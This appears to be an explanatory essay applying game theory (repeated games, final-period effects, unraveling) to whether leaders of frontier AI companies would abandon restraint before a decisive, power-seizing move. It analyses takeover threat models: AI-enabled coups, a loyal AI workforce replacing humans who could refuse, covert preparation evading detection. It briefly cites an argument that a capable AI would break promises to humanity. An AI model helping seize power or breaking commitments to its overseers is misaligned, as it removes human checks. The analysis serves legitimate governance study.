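# Final-period effects on the reputational incentives of technology leaders near transformative AI

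## Background: how the prospect of future dealings restrains people

People who expect to deal with one another again have a reason to behave well now. For example, a supplier who wants next year's order ships sound parts this year. If the supplier instead plans to close the business next month, that reason is gone, and only conscience, habit or fear of legal action keeps them from shipping bad parts. Economists call a change in conduct that happens because people expect no further dealings a last-period effect, or final-period effect.

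The leaders of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) may one day be in the second supplier's position, or believe that they are. At present, regulators, investors and the public can all penalize them for misconduct, and wanting to stay in good standing with those groups is one of the things that restrain them. It is less clear that they would still care about their standing if they believed they had one decisive move left, after which nobody could retaliate. The tools for analyzing this problem come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The simplest of these tools is a two-player game.

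### A single encounter

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Its name comes from a later story, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), about two arrested accomplices who can each inform on the other or stay silent. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Axelrod gives the payoffs in dollars. If both players cooperate, each gets $3. If both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

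If the other player cooperates, a player earns $5 by defecting and $3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player earns $1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so two self-interested players both defect and earn $1 each, although they would have earned $3 each if both had cooperated. Any payoffs ranked in the same order produce the same result.

Company leaders more often face a version in which the other side moves first. An investor provides money or a regulator grants a permit, and the leader then keeps or breaks the promise that went with it. David Hume described this problem in the eighteenth century with two farmers, one whose corn ripens today and one whose corn ripens tomorrow. Each needs the other's help with the harvest. The farmer who receives help first has no selfish reason to return it, so the neighbour, who foresees this, doesn't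 help, and both harvests rot. The expectation that a promise will be broken is enough to prevent the deal, even though nobody has broken one.

### The same encounter year after year

In a repeated game, the same parties face the same kind of choice again and again, and each can respond to what the other did before. Hume's farmers have something to lose by cheating if they expect to be neighbours for twenty harvests. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that many agreements hold only because cheating today would destroy later agreements worth more than the gain from cheating. In the simplest punishment strategy, which game theorists call GRIM, a party cooperates until the other side cheats and then never cooperates again.

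Telser's rule, from *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980), is that a party ends an agreement if and only if the gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of the gains from continuing. Present value depends on the discount factor, δ, which is how much next year's payoff counts today on a scale from 0 to 1. With δ at 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year counts as 9 now, and the same payoff the year after counts as 8.1.

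Suppose that honest dealing is worth 3 a year to a company's leader, in whatever units one likes. A breach brings 10 in the year it happens. The partner then ends the relationship, and the leader gets nothing from it in any later year. The value today of staying honest for good is

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + 3δ³ + …

Call this sum V. Everything after the first term is the same sum pushed back by one year, so V = 3 + δV, which gives V = 3/(1−δ). The value of a breach is 10. Honesty therefore pays if

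3/(1−δ) ≥ 10, that is, if δ ≥ 0.7.

| Discount factor δ | Value of honest dealing | Value of a breach | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | Breach |
| 0.5 | 6 | 10 | Breach |
| 0.7 | 10 | 10 | Neither: a tie |
| 0.9 | 30 | 10 | Honesty |
| 0.95 | 60 | 10 | Honesty |

Because every year looks like the one before, the leader's comparison has the same result each year, so a leader who would not cheat this year would not cheat next year either.

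Ordinary patience is enough to exceed the threshold of 0.7. A person who discounts the future at 5 percent a year has a δ of about 0.95, and the rate would have to be about 43 percent for δ to fall to 0.7. If a leader in this example cheats, impatience alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. Doubt about whether there will be a next year can lower δ much more easily. In his comments on Flood and Dresher's work, John Nash pointed out that the discount can be read as interest or as a fixed chance that the game ends after each round, and the mathematics barely changes. The yearly end probability, h, is the chance that a relationship ends within a given year. Axelrod calls the combined effect of patience and the chance of meeting again the "shadow of the future", meaning the influence that expected later dealings have on present conduct. The shadow is long when the parties will probably meet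 again and care about the next meeting.

More generally, if honesty brings c a year and a breach brings b once, honesty pays when δ is at least 1 − c/b. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences derives a condition of this form for a price cartel in which identical firms share a monopoly profit equally. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole profit once, after which every firm sells at cost and earns nothing. The cartel holds if δ is at least 0.5 with two firms and 0.9 with ten, because each of the ten gets a smaller share of the profit but could still take all of it once by undercutting. The prospect of future profit can thus sustain price-fixing as readily as honest trade, so a leader's good standing with partners does not prove that the public benefits.

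Robert Aumann, who shared the 2005 economics prize with Schelling, generalized the result in 1959. His version is now called the folk theorem, because many game theorists had believed it before anyone published a proof. It covers any average payoffs that the game can produce and that give each player at least the minimum the others could force on that player. If the game is repeated endlessly, some set of strategies yields those payoffs, and no player gains by departing from it alone. James Friedman, and later Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin, extended results of this kind to players who discount the future, provided that they do not discount it too much. Because the theorem allows steady mistrust, or cooperation two years in five, as well as steady cooperation, repetition makes restraint possible but does not ensure it. The 0.7 threshold holds for people who already expect a breach to end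 the relationship.

### What the condition takes for granted

Someone has to notice the breach soon after it happens. Axelrod argues that arms control agreements are stable only if the other side can detect violations before they accumulate. In the example, if a breach stays hidden for a year, so that the cheat collects 10 twice before the partner leaves, the threshold rises from 0.7 to about 0.84. The partner must also know whom to blame. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, a study of how repeat business keeps sellers honest about quality, assume that buyers know which firm made the product and are free to take their money elsewhere.

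Detecting a breach deters little unless someone can punish it and will. Punishment usually hurts the punisher too. A customer who drops a supplier has to find another, and a government that closes a company loses its taxes and its products. Game theorists therefore ask whether the punisher would still want to carry out the threat when the time came, a test they call subgame perfection. A threat that fails this test restrains only people who do not think it through. Weaker punishment also raises the threshold for δ. If partners keep dealing with the leader after a breach, but on worse terms that are worth 2 a year to the leader, honesty is the better choice only if δ is at least 0.875.

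Finally, the relationship has to continue. Axelrod's best-known example is the trenches of the First World War, where front-line soldiers on both sides often held their fire despite their commanders' orders. One soldier explained that nobody shelled the road that carried the enemy's rations because the enemy would then shell theirs. Small units faced each other across the same ground for long periods, so each could respond to the other in kind. Fear of retaliation cannot be separated from exhaustion or fellow feeling in this case, but the soldier gave retaliation as the reason, and friendship between the sides was an unlikely cause. Axelrod also describes diamond dealers who exchange millions of dollars' worth of stones on a handshake because they know they will trade with each other again. For dealings that would not naturally repeat, Schelling suggested dividing one large bargain into consecutive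 parts so that each side always has something left to lose. When both sides know exactly which round is the last, reasoning known as backward induction threatens cooperation in the earlier rounds as well.

The condition covers only the financial motive, because Klein and Leffler assume that managers maximise wealth and place no value on honesty for its own sake. Few real managers are like that, but the assumption is useful because it isolates the part of good conduct that depends on later dealings. That part is at risk when managers expect the dealings to end.

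### Who can punish the leader of an AI company

The "partner" in the example stands for any sanctioning partner, meaning any party that can punish misconduct afterwards. The leader of an AI company has many of them.

| Sanctioning partner | What it can withhold or impose |
|---|---|
| Regulators and courts | Permits and public contracts; fines and, for the leader in person, prison |
| Investors | The next round of money; support for keeping the leader in the job |
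| Suppliers | Chips, electricity and data-centre capacity |
| Staff | Their work, and their silence about what they have seen |
| Customers | Revenue |
| Rivals | Their own restraint, for instance under a joint promise to slow down |
| The public | Votes for politicians who leave the company alone |

These parties respond at different speeds. An engineer can resign the same afternoon, while a court case may take years. They also need not have suffered the breach themselves, since a leader who deceives one investor may be found out by others. Reputation is what others believe about how an actor will behave, based on what they have seen. Because of it, a leader who breaks faith with one partner can lose dealings with the rest, which makes the yearly 3 in the example larger than it would be from any single relationship. Reputation also leaves room for observers to wonder whether the leader is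 a committed type, who keeps faith whatever the gain from breaking it.

Staff can restrain a leader because every large undertaking has so far needed people who could refuse to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group might use advanced AI to seize power, counts the leaders of frontier AI projects among those most likely to try, alongside heads of state and military officials. The report notes that even dictators have relied on others to stay in power, since armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants. It warns that an AI workforce loyal to one person could replace them. If that happened, fewer people could punish a leader by withholding cooperation, even before the leader made any open move.

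### Transformative AI and the decisive move

The term transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky, who was setting priorities for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. It adds more concrete tests, any of which would probably be enough. One is AI that can do, at similar cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of the world's wages. Another is surveillance or autonomous weapons advanced enough to drive a change of that size by themselves. The definition doesn't require AI to be conscious or to have a human range of abilities.

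Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. In this report, transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A popular product or a profitable industry does not qualify. According to the *Introduction to “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, the leaders of frontier AI companies describe AI that matches human intelligence as years rather than decades away. Their conduct depends more on when they expect this AI to arrive than on whether they are right.

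A decisive move is an act that, if it succeeds, leaves nobody able to punish the person who made it. Taking control of a government with the help of obedient AI systems would be one. Lying to investors and then retiring abroad would not be, however large the sum, because courts and creditors could still pursue the leader. An irreversible act is not always decisive, since a regulator can still punish a company for releasing a dangerous system that nobody can recall. A leader who attempts a decisive move and fails faces sanctions from every partner at once.

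In the example of 3 against 10, the leader keeps promises because partners will be there in later years to reward honesty and remember a breach. This incentive may weaken if the leader thinks others will be able to respond to only one more move.

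## The argument that one last decisive move removes the restraint

The argument that a decisive move would free a leader from this restraint has four premises:

1. Reputation restrains a leader only through losses that the leader expects to suffer later.
2. Near transformative AI, some move would put the person who made it beyond the reach of those losses.
3. A leader could recognise that move in time to make it.
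4. Nothing else would hold the leader back.

If the first three premises are true, concern for reputation gives a leader no reason to refrain from the move. Conscience or staff who refuse to help might still stop the leader. Predicting that the leader will act therefore also requires premise 4, and the attempt has to be worth more to the leader than honest dealing.

Premise 2 is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's concept of a decisive strategic advantage, "the level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes this definition and proposes a more specific test, which is whether an actor has an effective answer to every move its opponents could make. Premise 2 requires less than world domination, because a leader who seized a single country would also be out of reach if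 no foreign power could intervene.

Leaders act on their beliefs, so premise 2 can affect their conduct even if it is false. A leader who wrongly thinks a move is decisive feels the same temptation, and finds out afterwards that courts and rivals can still respond.

### Who has made the argument

The reasoning is much older than AI. In the Renascence Editions text of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes replies to an imagined opponent, the Foole, who thinks it reasonable to break agreements whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes points out that, by this reasoning, an heir who murders his father, the king, to get the crown would not be acting against reason. The example is hard for Hobbes because a king has no court above him.

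Writers on AI safety forums have applied similar reasoning to whoever controls the most advanced AI. One commenter argues that powerful people behave tolerably today because of the rule of law, outside oversight and the difficulty of recruiting conspirators, and that advanced AI could weaken all of these. The commenter adds that very fast AI progress would make the situation less like a repeated game and more like a single round, since dead opponents cannot retaliate. Another forum writer accepts that the prisoner's dilemma doesn't fit exactly but thinks it comes close, because the people controlling a self-improving AI could be fairly sure of surviving and prospering if they struck first.

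A blog post, *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), sets out the argument more formally, as a two-player game. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The players, who may be countries or companies, rank four outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Each gets 3 if both cooperate, and a player who defects alone gets 4. Overfishing starts with the same ranking, but repeated dealings and a shrinking catch eventually make cooperation the best outcome for everyone. The post claims that nothing similar happens with AGI, because in the most pessimistic accounts whoever reaches AGI first locks in the result. This matters even if the prize isn't real, as long as the people who decide believe in it.

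Others have made the argument about AI systems themselves. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* (If Anyone Builds It), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a young AI that offers humanity a share of the future in return for being allowed to grow. The researchers advise against the deal because nobody could punish the AI for breaking its word once it was much more capable than people.

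All of these modern statements are informal. The forum writers don't say how likely success is or how bad failure would be. The blog post ranks defecting alone above cooperating, but a ranking can't show how much better one option is, so it can't settle whether a risky attempt is worth making. The post also treats a company as one player, although a chief executive and the company's staff may want different things.

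*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI companies that choose at every moment how fast to advance. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the more capable company's AI is ahead of that research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, only holding back is stable when it is high, and either can be stable in between. No move in the model is decisive, because a company that pulls ahead earns more but its rival survives and can speed up in reply. The model therefore covers restraint between companies that keep dealing with each other, but not the decisive move that the forum writers have in mind.

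### Three situations that look alike

When people say that AI turns a repeated game into a one-shot game, they may mean that dealings are about to end, that the gain from a breach has become unusually large, or that nobody can punish it. Different things can still restrain a leader in each case.

| Situation | Example | What can still restrain the leader |
|---|---|---|
| No future dealings | A leader sells the company and retires next month | Courts, which can fine or jail a retired person |
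| A large temptation while dealings go on | A leader could break one promise for ten times the usual gain | The loss of later dealings, if they are worth more than the gain |
| Escape from punishment | A leader controls the courts and the police | Conscience, or helpers who refuse |

The security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a post by Aleatha Parker-Wood in *One-Shot vs. Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that helps to distinguish retirement from escaping punishment. She writes that shaming and ostracism work only on people who will deal with the group again, while legal punishment works if the authorities can catch the offender and the penalty exceeds the gain. In the earlier example, a leader in the final year earns 3 by honesty and 10 by a breach. Reputation no longer matters, but a fine of 8 that was sure to be imposed would leave only 2 from the breach, less than the leader would earn by honesty.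 If the authorities caught only half of all offenders, the fine would have to exceed 14.

Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) analysed a large temptation that arises while dealings continue in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*. In the 1984 working-paper version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, several firms keep prices high without a formal agreement, and in each period they observe demand before setting prices. Undercutting brings a single gain followed by lasting punishment, as in the price cartel described earlier. The punishment depends on average future demand, so it is the same in a boom as in a slump, but the gain depends on current demand, so it is larger in a boom.

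Suppose there are two such firms, and each would lose 10 in future profits if the arrangement collapsed. In an ordinary period each earns 6, and a firm that undercuts the other gains the other's 6 as well. That is less than the 10 it would lose, so neither firm cheats. In a boom each would earn 15 at the full cartel price, and the extra 15 from undercutting would exceed the 10 lost. The firms therefore lower their price until each earns 10 and neither gains by cheating, so cooperation weakens during the boom but does not end.

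Rotemberg and Saloner cite railroads in the 1880s, the car industry in the 1950s and the price of cement as support. The wider evidence is mixed. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of manufacturing industries, found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions. But it found that prices in industries with high profit margins moved against the business cycle more than prices elsewhere, as the model predicts.

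The partners of an AI company could likewise divide a large bargain into parts, as Schelling suggested, so that the leader has less to take at one time. An investor could pay in instalments, and a regulator could approve a new system in stages. These measures would not restrain a leader who had already escaped punishment.

### Why patience may not help

In the example of 3 against 10, patience favoured honesty because a breach paid only once. A successful decisive move might pay every year. Suppose that success brings 10 a year for ever and failure brings nothing from then on. If p is the chance of success, the attempt is worth 10p/(1−δ), while honesty is worth 3/(1−δ). The attempt pays if

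10p/(1−δ) > 3/(1−δ), that is, if p > 0.3.

The discount factor cancels out because a more patient leader places a higher value on both honest dealing and the prize, in the same proportion. In this example, choosing leaders who care about the long run would therefore not make an attempt less likely.

Patience can even make conflict worse. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, modelled rivals in conflict over time and found that they wasted more when they valued the future more. They also wasted more when resources could grow more, when they had more resources to begin with, and when conflict was more effective. The model was not about AI, but people expect transformative AI to bring rapid economic growth and more effective means of attack.

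In *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2009) explain how this can happen even when the rivals can settle. Two parties compete for a prize of 100 in every period. If they settle, they share the prize, but each has to spend 30 per period on arms or lawyers to protect its share. If they fight, they destroy 30 of the prize once. The winner then keeps the whole prize in every later period and needs no more arms, because the loser can't fight again. Fighting thus costs the two of them 30 now and saves them 60 in every later period. The savings are worth 60δ/(1−δ) today, which exceeds 30 if the discount factor δ is above one third.

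The folk theorem does not show that cooperation can be sustained here, because it relies on threats of punishment and the loser of a decisive move can no longer punish the winner. The result also depends on the rivals being unable to make a binding agreement to disarm, which would save them the cost of arms without a fight.

McBride and Skaperdas tested the prediction on 72 people at a university laboratory in Los Angeles. People in pairs chose whether to split a stream of points or flip a coin for it, and they flipped if either person wanted to. Splitting gave each person 20 points a round. The winner of a flip got 40 points in that round and 100 in every later round, while the loser lost 30 points and then got nothing. The experimenters varied the chance that the match would continue after each round.

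| Chance of another round | Expected points per person from splitting | Expected points per person from a flip | Share of choices for a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% |

A longer expected future made people more willing to gamble on a lasting prize. However, nobody in the experiment had to break a promise, and at the two higher probabilities a flip raised both players' expected earnings. A leader who makes a decisive move would be taking something from people who had trusted that leader, and more people may refuse to do that than refused to flip in the experiment.

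In Fudenberg and Koh's model, patience instead makes it easier for companies to hold back, because the feared disaster ends both companies' profits and those that value the future more have more to lose. Patience therefore favours restraint if leaders expect everyone to lose their future gains after a breach, but it can favour attempting a decisive move if they expect the winner to continue to benefit.

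### The move is last only if it succeeds

The main reply to the argument is that an attempt may fail, and a failed attempt leaves every sanctioning partner in place. Hobbes gave a version of this reply to the Foole. He wrote that a rebel cannot reasonably expect to win the crown, and that a lucky success doesn't make a bad gamble sensible. He added that people need allies to survive, and that nobody would knowingly accept an ally who thinks betrayal reasonable. AI that can do the work of human helpers would weaken this second point. Hobbes also warned that a successful usurper teaches others to try the same thing, but if they could succeed too, the usurper's own move was not decisive.

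The cost of failure changes the arithmetic considerably. With δ at 0.9, honesty is worth 30 and a prize of 10 a year is worth 100. If a failed leader ends up with nothing, the attempt pays when 100p exceeds 30, so a chance of 0.30 is enough. Now suppose that a failed leader also goes to prison and loses a fortune, and would give up 50 to avoid this. The attempt then pays if

100p − 50(1−p) > 30, that is, if p > 80/150, or about 0.53.

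The effect of patience depends on when the loss occurs. If failure brings an immediate loss of 50 regardless of the leader's patience, a more patient leader needs a smaller chance of success to justify the move.

| Discount factor δ | Value of honesty | Value of the prize | Chance needed if failure brings nothing | Chance needed if failure costs 50 at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
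| 0.9 | 30 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 0.95 | 60 | 200 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

A loss of 5 a year forever also amounts to 50 when δ is 0.9. If the punishment is a permanent yearly loss like this, the needed chance stays at 0.53 for every value of δ, because greater patience also gives the punishment more weight.

Punishment deters leaders much less when they are confident of success. With δ at 0.9, a leader who sees an 80% chance of success will make the attempt unless failure would mean a loss of at least 250. At 90%, the loss must be at least 600, which is twenty times the value of honest dealing, and few penalties that a court can impose would be that severe. Overconfidence could therefore undo much of the deterrent effect.

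A covert attempt also has to stay hidden until it succeeds. Suppose an attempt is certain to work if nobody discovers it, discovery means failure and a loss of 50, and each month of preparation carries a 5 percent chance of discovery. The chance of staying hidden for twelve months is 0.95¹², or about 0.54, which is barely above the 0.53 the leader needs. A thirteenth month would lower it to 0.51. More or better observers would shorten the time available. One forum writer who doubts the argument suggests that rival AI teams could do much of this watching, and that more teams would form a stronger coalition against an aggressor.

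Secrecy can also help the leader. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival sees a company's new capabilities only after a delay. A longer delay lets the company build a larger lead before the rival can respond, which makes restraint harder to sustain. They conclude that transparency about companies' internal capabilities is important.

The same secrecy is a problem for premise 3, that a leader could recognise the decisive move in time. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) questions whether there is any fixed level of ability at which an AI becomes dominant. Dominance usually depends on how far the leading system is ahead of its rivals, and a small lead is usually not enough. Rivals may also share the breakthrough that was supposed to create the gap. A leader would therefore have to know what the company's own system could do and what competitors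 and governments had built, including what they were hiding. The leader would also have to be confident that the company could control its own system, and *Why AGI is not like climate change* notes that racing to build it makes control less likely.

### Which premises are conceptual and which are empirical

Premise 1 is partly a matter of definition. If a leader values a good reputation only for the dealings it brings, it has no value once those dealings no longer matter. How much of people's restraint depends on future dealings is an empirical question. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* supports the premise. It found that in laboratory games with a random end, the prospect of further rounds significantly reduced opportunistic behaviour. Leaders who want to be remembered well are an exception, because they care what people think of them even when nobody can penalise them.

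Premise 2 is also partly conceptual, since a decisive move by definition leaves nobody able to punish whoever makes it. Whether any available act is decisive in this sense depends on technology, rival companies and what governments can do. Premise 3 is empirical and concerns what leaders can know about their rivals and their own systems.

Premise 4 is also an empirical claim, about character, law and the willingness of other people to help. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that people evolved a general distaste for lying and cheating because natural selection could not easily make them keep promises only when their reputation was at stake. If so, some leaders would keep their promises even after the reason for doing so had gone. *If Anyone Builds It* also points out that European colonists broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist, and that many people who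 rose to power betrayed backers they no longer needed.

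## Unraveling: how an expected end can undo cooperation from the start

A regulator who expects a company's leader to break commitments at the last opportunity may stop trusting that leader long before then. A leader who foresees the loss of trust has less reason to behave well in the meantime, and may break commitments earlier too. Unraveling is this backward spread of a last-period effect, round by round, because each earlier round becomes the last one that matters. Game theorists trace it by backward induction, working out what people would do in the final round, using that answer to work out the round before, and so on back to the first.

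### Three permits

Suppose a company needs a new permit in each of three years, and both sides know that there will be no fourth. Each year the regulator grants or refuses the permit. If it grants the permit, the company's leader keeps or breaks the safety promises that came with it. As in the earlier example, the leader gains 3 from keeping the promises and 10 from breaking them. The regulator gains 2 if the leader keeps them and loses 8 if the leader breaks them. A refusal gives both sides nothing. The regulator's only punishment is to refuse later permits, and δ is 1, so payoffs in later years count as much as payoffs now.

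In year three, the leader has no later permit to lose. A breach pays 10 and honesty pays 3, so the leader would break the promises. The regulator foresees this and refuses the permit.

In year two, the leader knows that the regulator will refuse the last permit whatever happens now. Keeping the promises brings 3 and breaking them brings 10, with nothing afterward in either case. The leader would break them, so the regulator refuses this permit too.

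In year one, the regulator will refuse both later permits whatever the leader does now, so the leader again compares 3 with 10. The regulator therefore refuses the first permit too, and both sides end with nothing. Three years of honest dealing would have given the leader 9 and the regulator 6.

Cooperation fails at the start because the regulator looks ahead and the leader knows it, not just because the leader is greedy. If the regulator simply granted permits until the first breach, the leader would comply for two years and breach in the third, earning 3 + 3 + 10 = 16 instead of the 10 from a breach in year one. The conclusion is the same with thirty permits instead of three, but the argument takes more steps.

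### The chain store and the centipede

The economist Reinhard Selten found this conclusion hard to believe. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten 1974, a working paper published in a journal in 1978) describes a chain with branches in 20 towns. Each town has one potential competitor, and these competitors decide in turn whether to open a shop. If a competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If it enters, the chain can either share the market, which gives each side 2, or start a price war, which gives both 0.

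In the twentieth town, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it would share the market, and the competitor enters. A price war in the nineteenth town would therefore deter nobody, and the same reasoning runs back to the first town. All 20 competitors enter, and the chain earns 2 in each town, for a total of 40. But if the chain threatened a price war in the first 17 towns and all 17 competitors believed it and stayed out, the chain would earn 5 in each of those towns and 2 in each of the last three, for a total of 91. Even if it had to fight ten of the 17, earning nothing in those towns, before the other seven stayed out, it would earn 41.

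The chain's position is closer to a regulator's than to a company leader's. A regulator may threaten to close any company that breaks the rules, even though closing one also hurts the regulator. If everyone knows which company is the last, the regulator has no reason to accept that harm in the final case, and the threat stops deterring the earlier companies too. Unraveling can therefore weaken the fear of punishment as well as trust in promises.

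Selten accepted the logic but said he would fight if he were in the chain's place. Kaneko and Ishikawa (2023), in *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox*, quote his impression that most people share this inclination. Mathematically trained people, he wrote, see that the argument is valid but refuse "to accept it as a guide to practical behavior". To explain this, he proposed that people decide at three levels, which he called routine, imagination and reasoning. Someone can follow the induction at the level of reasoning and still act on routine or imagination.

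The centipede game, from Rosenthal's *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (1981), makes the conflict starker. Two players take turns to stop the game or let it continue. Kaneko and Ishikawa use a 100-move version in which each player gets 2 if the first player stops at once and 202 if nobody ever stops. But at move 100 the second player can get 203 by stopping, which leaves the first player with 197. The first player would do better to stop at move 99 and take 198. Each earlier move presents the same kind of choice, so by backward induction, the first player should take 2 at the start and give up the chance of 202.

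Rosenthal thought that sensible players would allow for some doubt about each other, and he showed how a small doubt can grow. In his shorter version of the game, the last player gains 1 by stopping. If everyone expects that player to stop with probability 0.9 instead of 1, the player before gets 8 by stopping and can expect 7.3 by continuing. Because this gap of 0.7 is smaller than the last player's gap of 1, Rosenthal's rule gives a larger chance of continuing, 0.22 instead of 0.1. One move earlier the chance is about 0.36, and it reaches 1 before the induction gets back to the start. He argued by similar reasoning that the chain store would deter many of its competitors.

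This escape works only if the temptation at the end is small. Rosenthal's rule sets the probability of the better choice at 0.5 plus 0.4 times the gain from it, up to a maximum of 1, so a gain of 1.25 or more makes that choice certain. A decisive move offers far more than 7 on the same scale, but even a leader who gains 7 by breaking the last promise would certainly break it, so there would be no initial doubt to grow.

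### What the result depends on

The permit game unravels under three conditions:

- **A commonly known last round.** Both sides know which permit is the last, both know that the other knows, and so on without end.
- **Common knowledge of rationality.** Both sides choose whatever pays them best, and this too is common knowledge.
- **A single equilibrium in the one-round game.** An equilibrium is a set of choices from which nobody gains by departing alone. With one permit left, the only result that fits this description is a refusal.

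Without a known last round, backward induction has nowhere to start, although cooperation can still fail if the chance of another round falls low enough. The induction also requires common knowledge that both sides are rational. This condition fails if the regulator thinks the leader may be a committed type, who cooperates whatever the payoff, and even a small chance of this can support trust in the early rounds.

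#### Several equilibria in the last round

Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, showed that cooperation can survive a known end. Under weak conditions, a long enough finite game can produce average payoffs close to any that the folk theorem allows for endless repetition. The main condition is that each player does better in one equilibrium of the one-round game than in another, so players can use the last rounds to reward or punish earlier behavior.

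Suppose the company and the regulator must also work together for two years after the last permit, using either an open or a closed accident-reporting system. If both use the open system, the leader gets 6 a year. If both use the closed one, the leader gets 1. If they choose different systems, neither side gets anything, so neither gains by switching alone. The regulator can therefore promise the open system after three honest years and the closed system after any breach. If the leader breaches the last permit, it gains 7 but loses 5 in each of the two later years, or 10 in total. The leader therefore keeps its promises, and the regulator can safely grant all three permits. One year of joint work would not be enough, because the leader would lose only 5 by breaching.

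Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, showed that an even weaker condition on the one-round game is both necessary and sufficient. One player must have two different equilibrium payoffs. The others must be able to use these to control that player's conduct and so reward or punish a second player, and the chain must eventually reach everyone.

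*The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) treats the problem more generally by dividing a repeated game into a long series of rounds and an "end-game" that follows. Cooperation in the long series can survive if the end-game holds a severe enough threat against each player; the length of the end-game matters much less. This is discouraging for a decisive move, because a leader who succeeds has nothing to fear from any later round. The accident-reporting system restrains the leader only if the regulator still has something to offer or withhold after the last permit.

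#### Players who ignore small gains

The economist Roy Radner relaxed the assumption that people pursue every gain, however small. In *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (2009), a reprint of his 1980 paper, he considered firms that settle for getting close to their best response. If an industry lasts long enough, such firms can sustain cooperation for most of its life.

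In the permit game, a leader who breaks the last promise gains 7 once, which averages about 2.3 a round over three rounds but only 0.07 over 100. A leader who ignores average gains below 0.1 would not break the last of 100 promises, so the regulator could grant the last permit and the induction would never start.

One objection to this reasoning, which Benoît and Krishna describe, is that a gain may be small on average but large in total. Game theorists can instead assume that players ignore gains that are small in total, but near the end even such a gain may be a large share of what remains. The gain from a decisive move is large by any measure. If success is certain and worth 100, and honesty is worth 3, the leader gains 97 by making the move. The average gain would fall to 0.1 only over 970 rounds, and few leaders can expect to make that many important decisions before transformative AI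 arrives.

### Whether a surprising move would break the argument

The induction also faces a philosophical objection from Pettit and Sugden's *The Backward Induction Paradox* (1989). The argument for refusing the first permit relies on what the leader would do if the regulator granted it. But a rational regulator was supposed to refuse, so a leader who received the permit would have to revise some belief about the regulator. Pettit and Sugden argued that one cannot assume the players would still believe, after such a surprise, that later choices would be rational.

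The revised belief could change the leader's best choice. Suppose the leader concludes that the regulator will probably grant the next permit too, as long as the leader stays honest this year. Staying honest now and breaching next year brings 3 + 10 = 13 if the regulator grants that permit. Breaching now brings 10 and ends the permits. The leader does better to stay honest this year if the chance of a second permit is above 0.7. A regulator who anticipates this has some reason to grant the first permit, although by the induction a rational regulator would refuse it.

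Rosenthal had noticed a similar difficulty in 1981, and several other theorists, including Ken Binmore, criticised the induction in the late 1980s. Binmore claimed that rational players need not follow the induction after someone has departed from it, and he later wrote that this claim had become generally accepted.

Robert Aumann defended the induction in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995). He proved that if players take turns, see every earlier move, and have common knowledge that they are all rational, they will follow the backward induction path. His proof assumes that each player would choose rationally at every point in the game, even points the player knows nobody will reach. Critics objected to this assumption because it concerns what people would do after a move that rational players never make.

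*On the Centipede Game* (Aumann, 1998) gives a proof for the centipede game that doesn't need it. Suppose the players are certain at the start that every move anyone actually makes will be rational. Take the latest move that play could reach under this assumption, and suppose it isn't the first. The player who moved just before it knew that the other player would stop next, and would have earned more by stopping instead of continuing. Continuing was therefore irrational, which contradicts the assumption. So the first player must stop at the first move.

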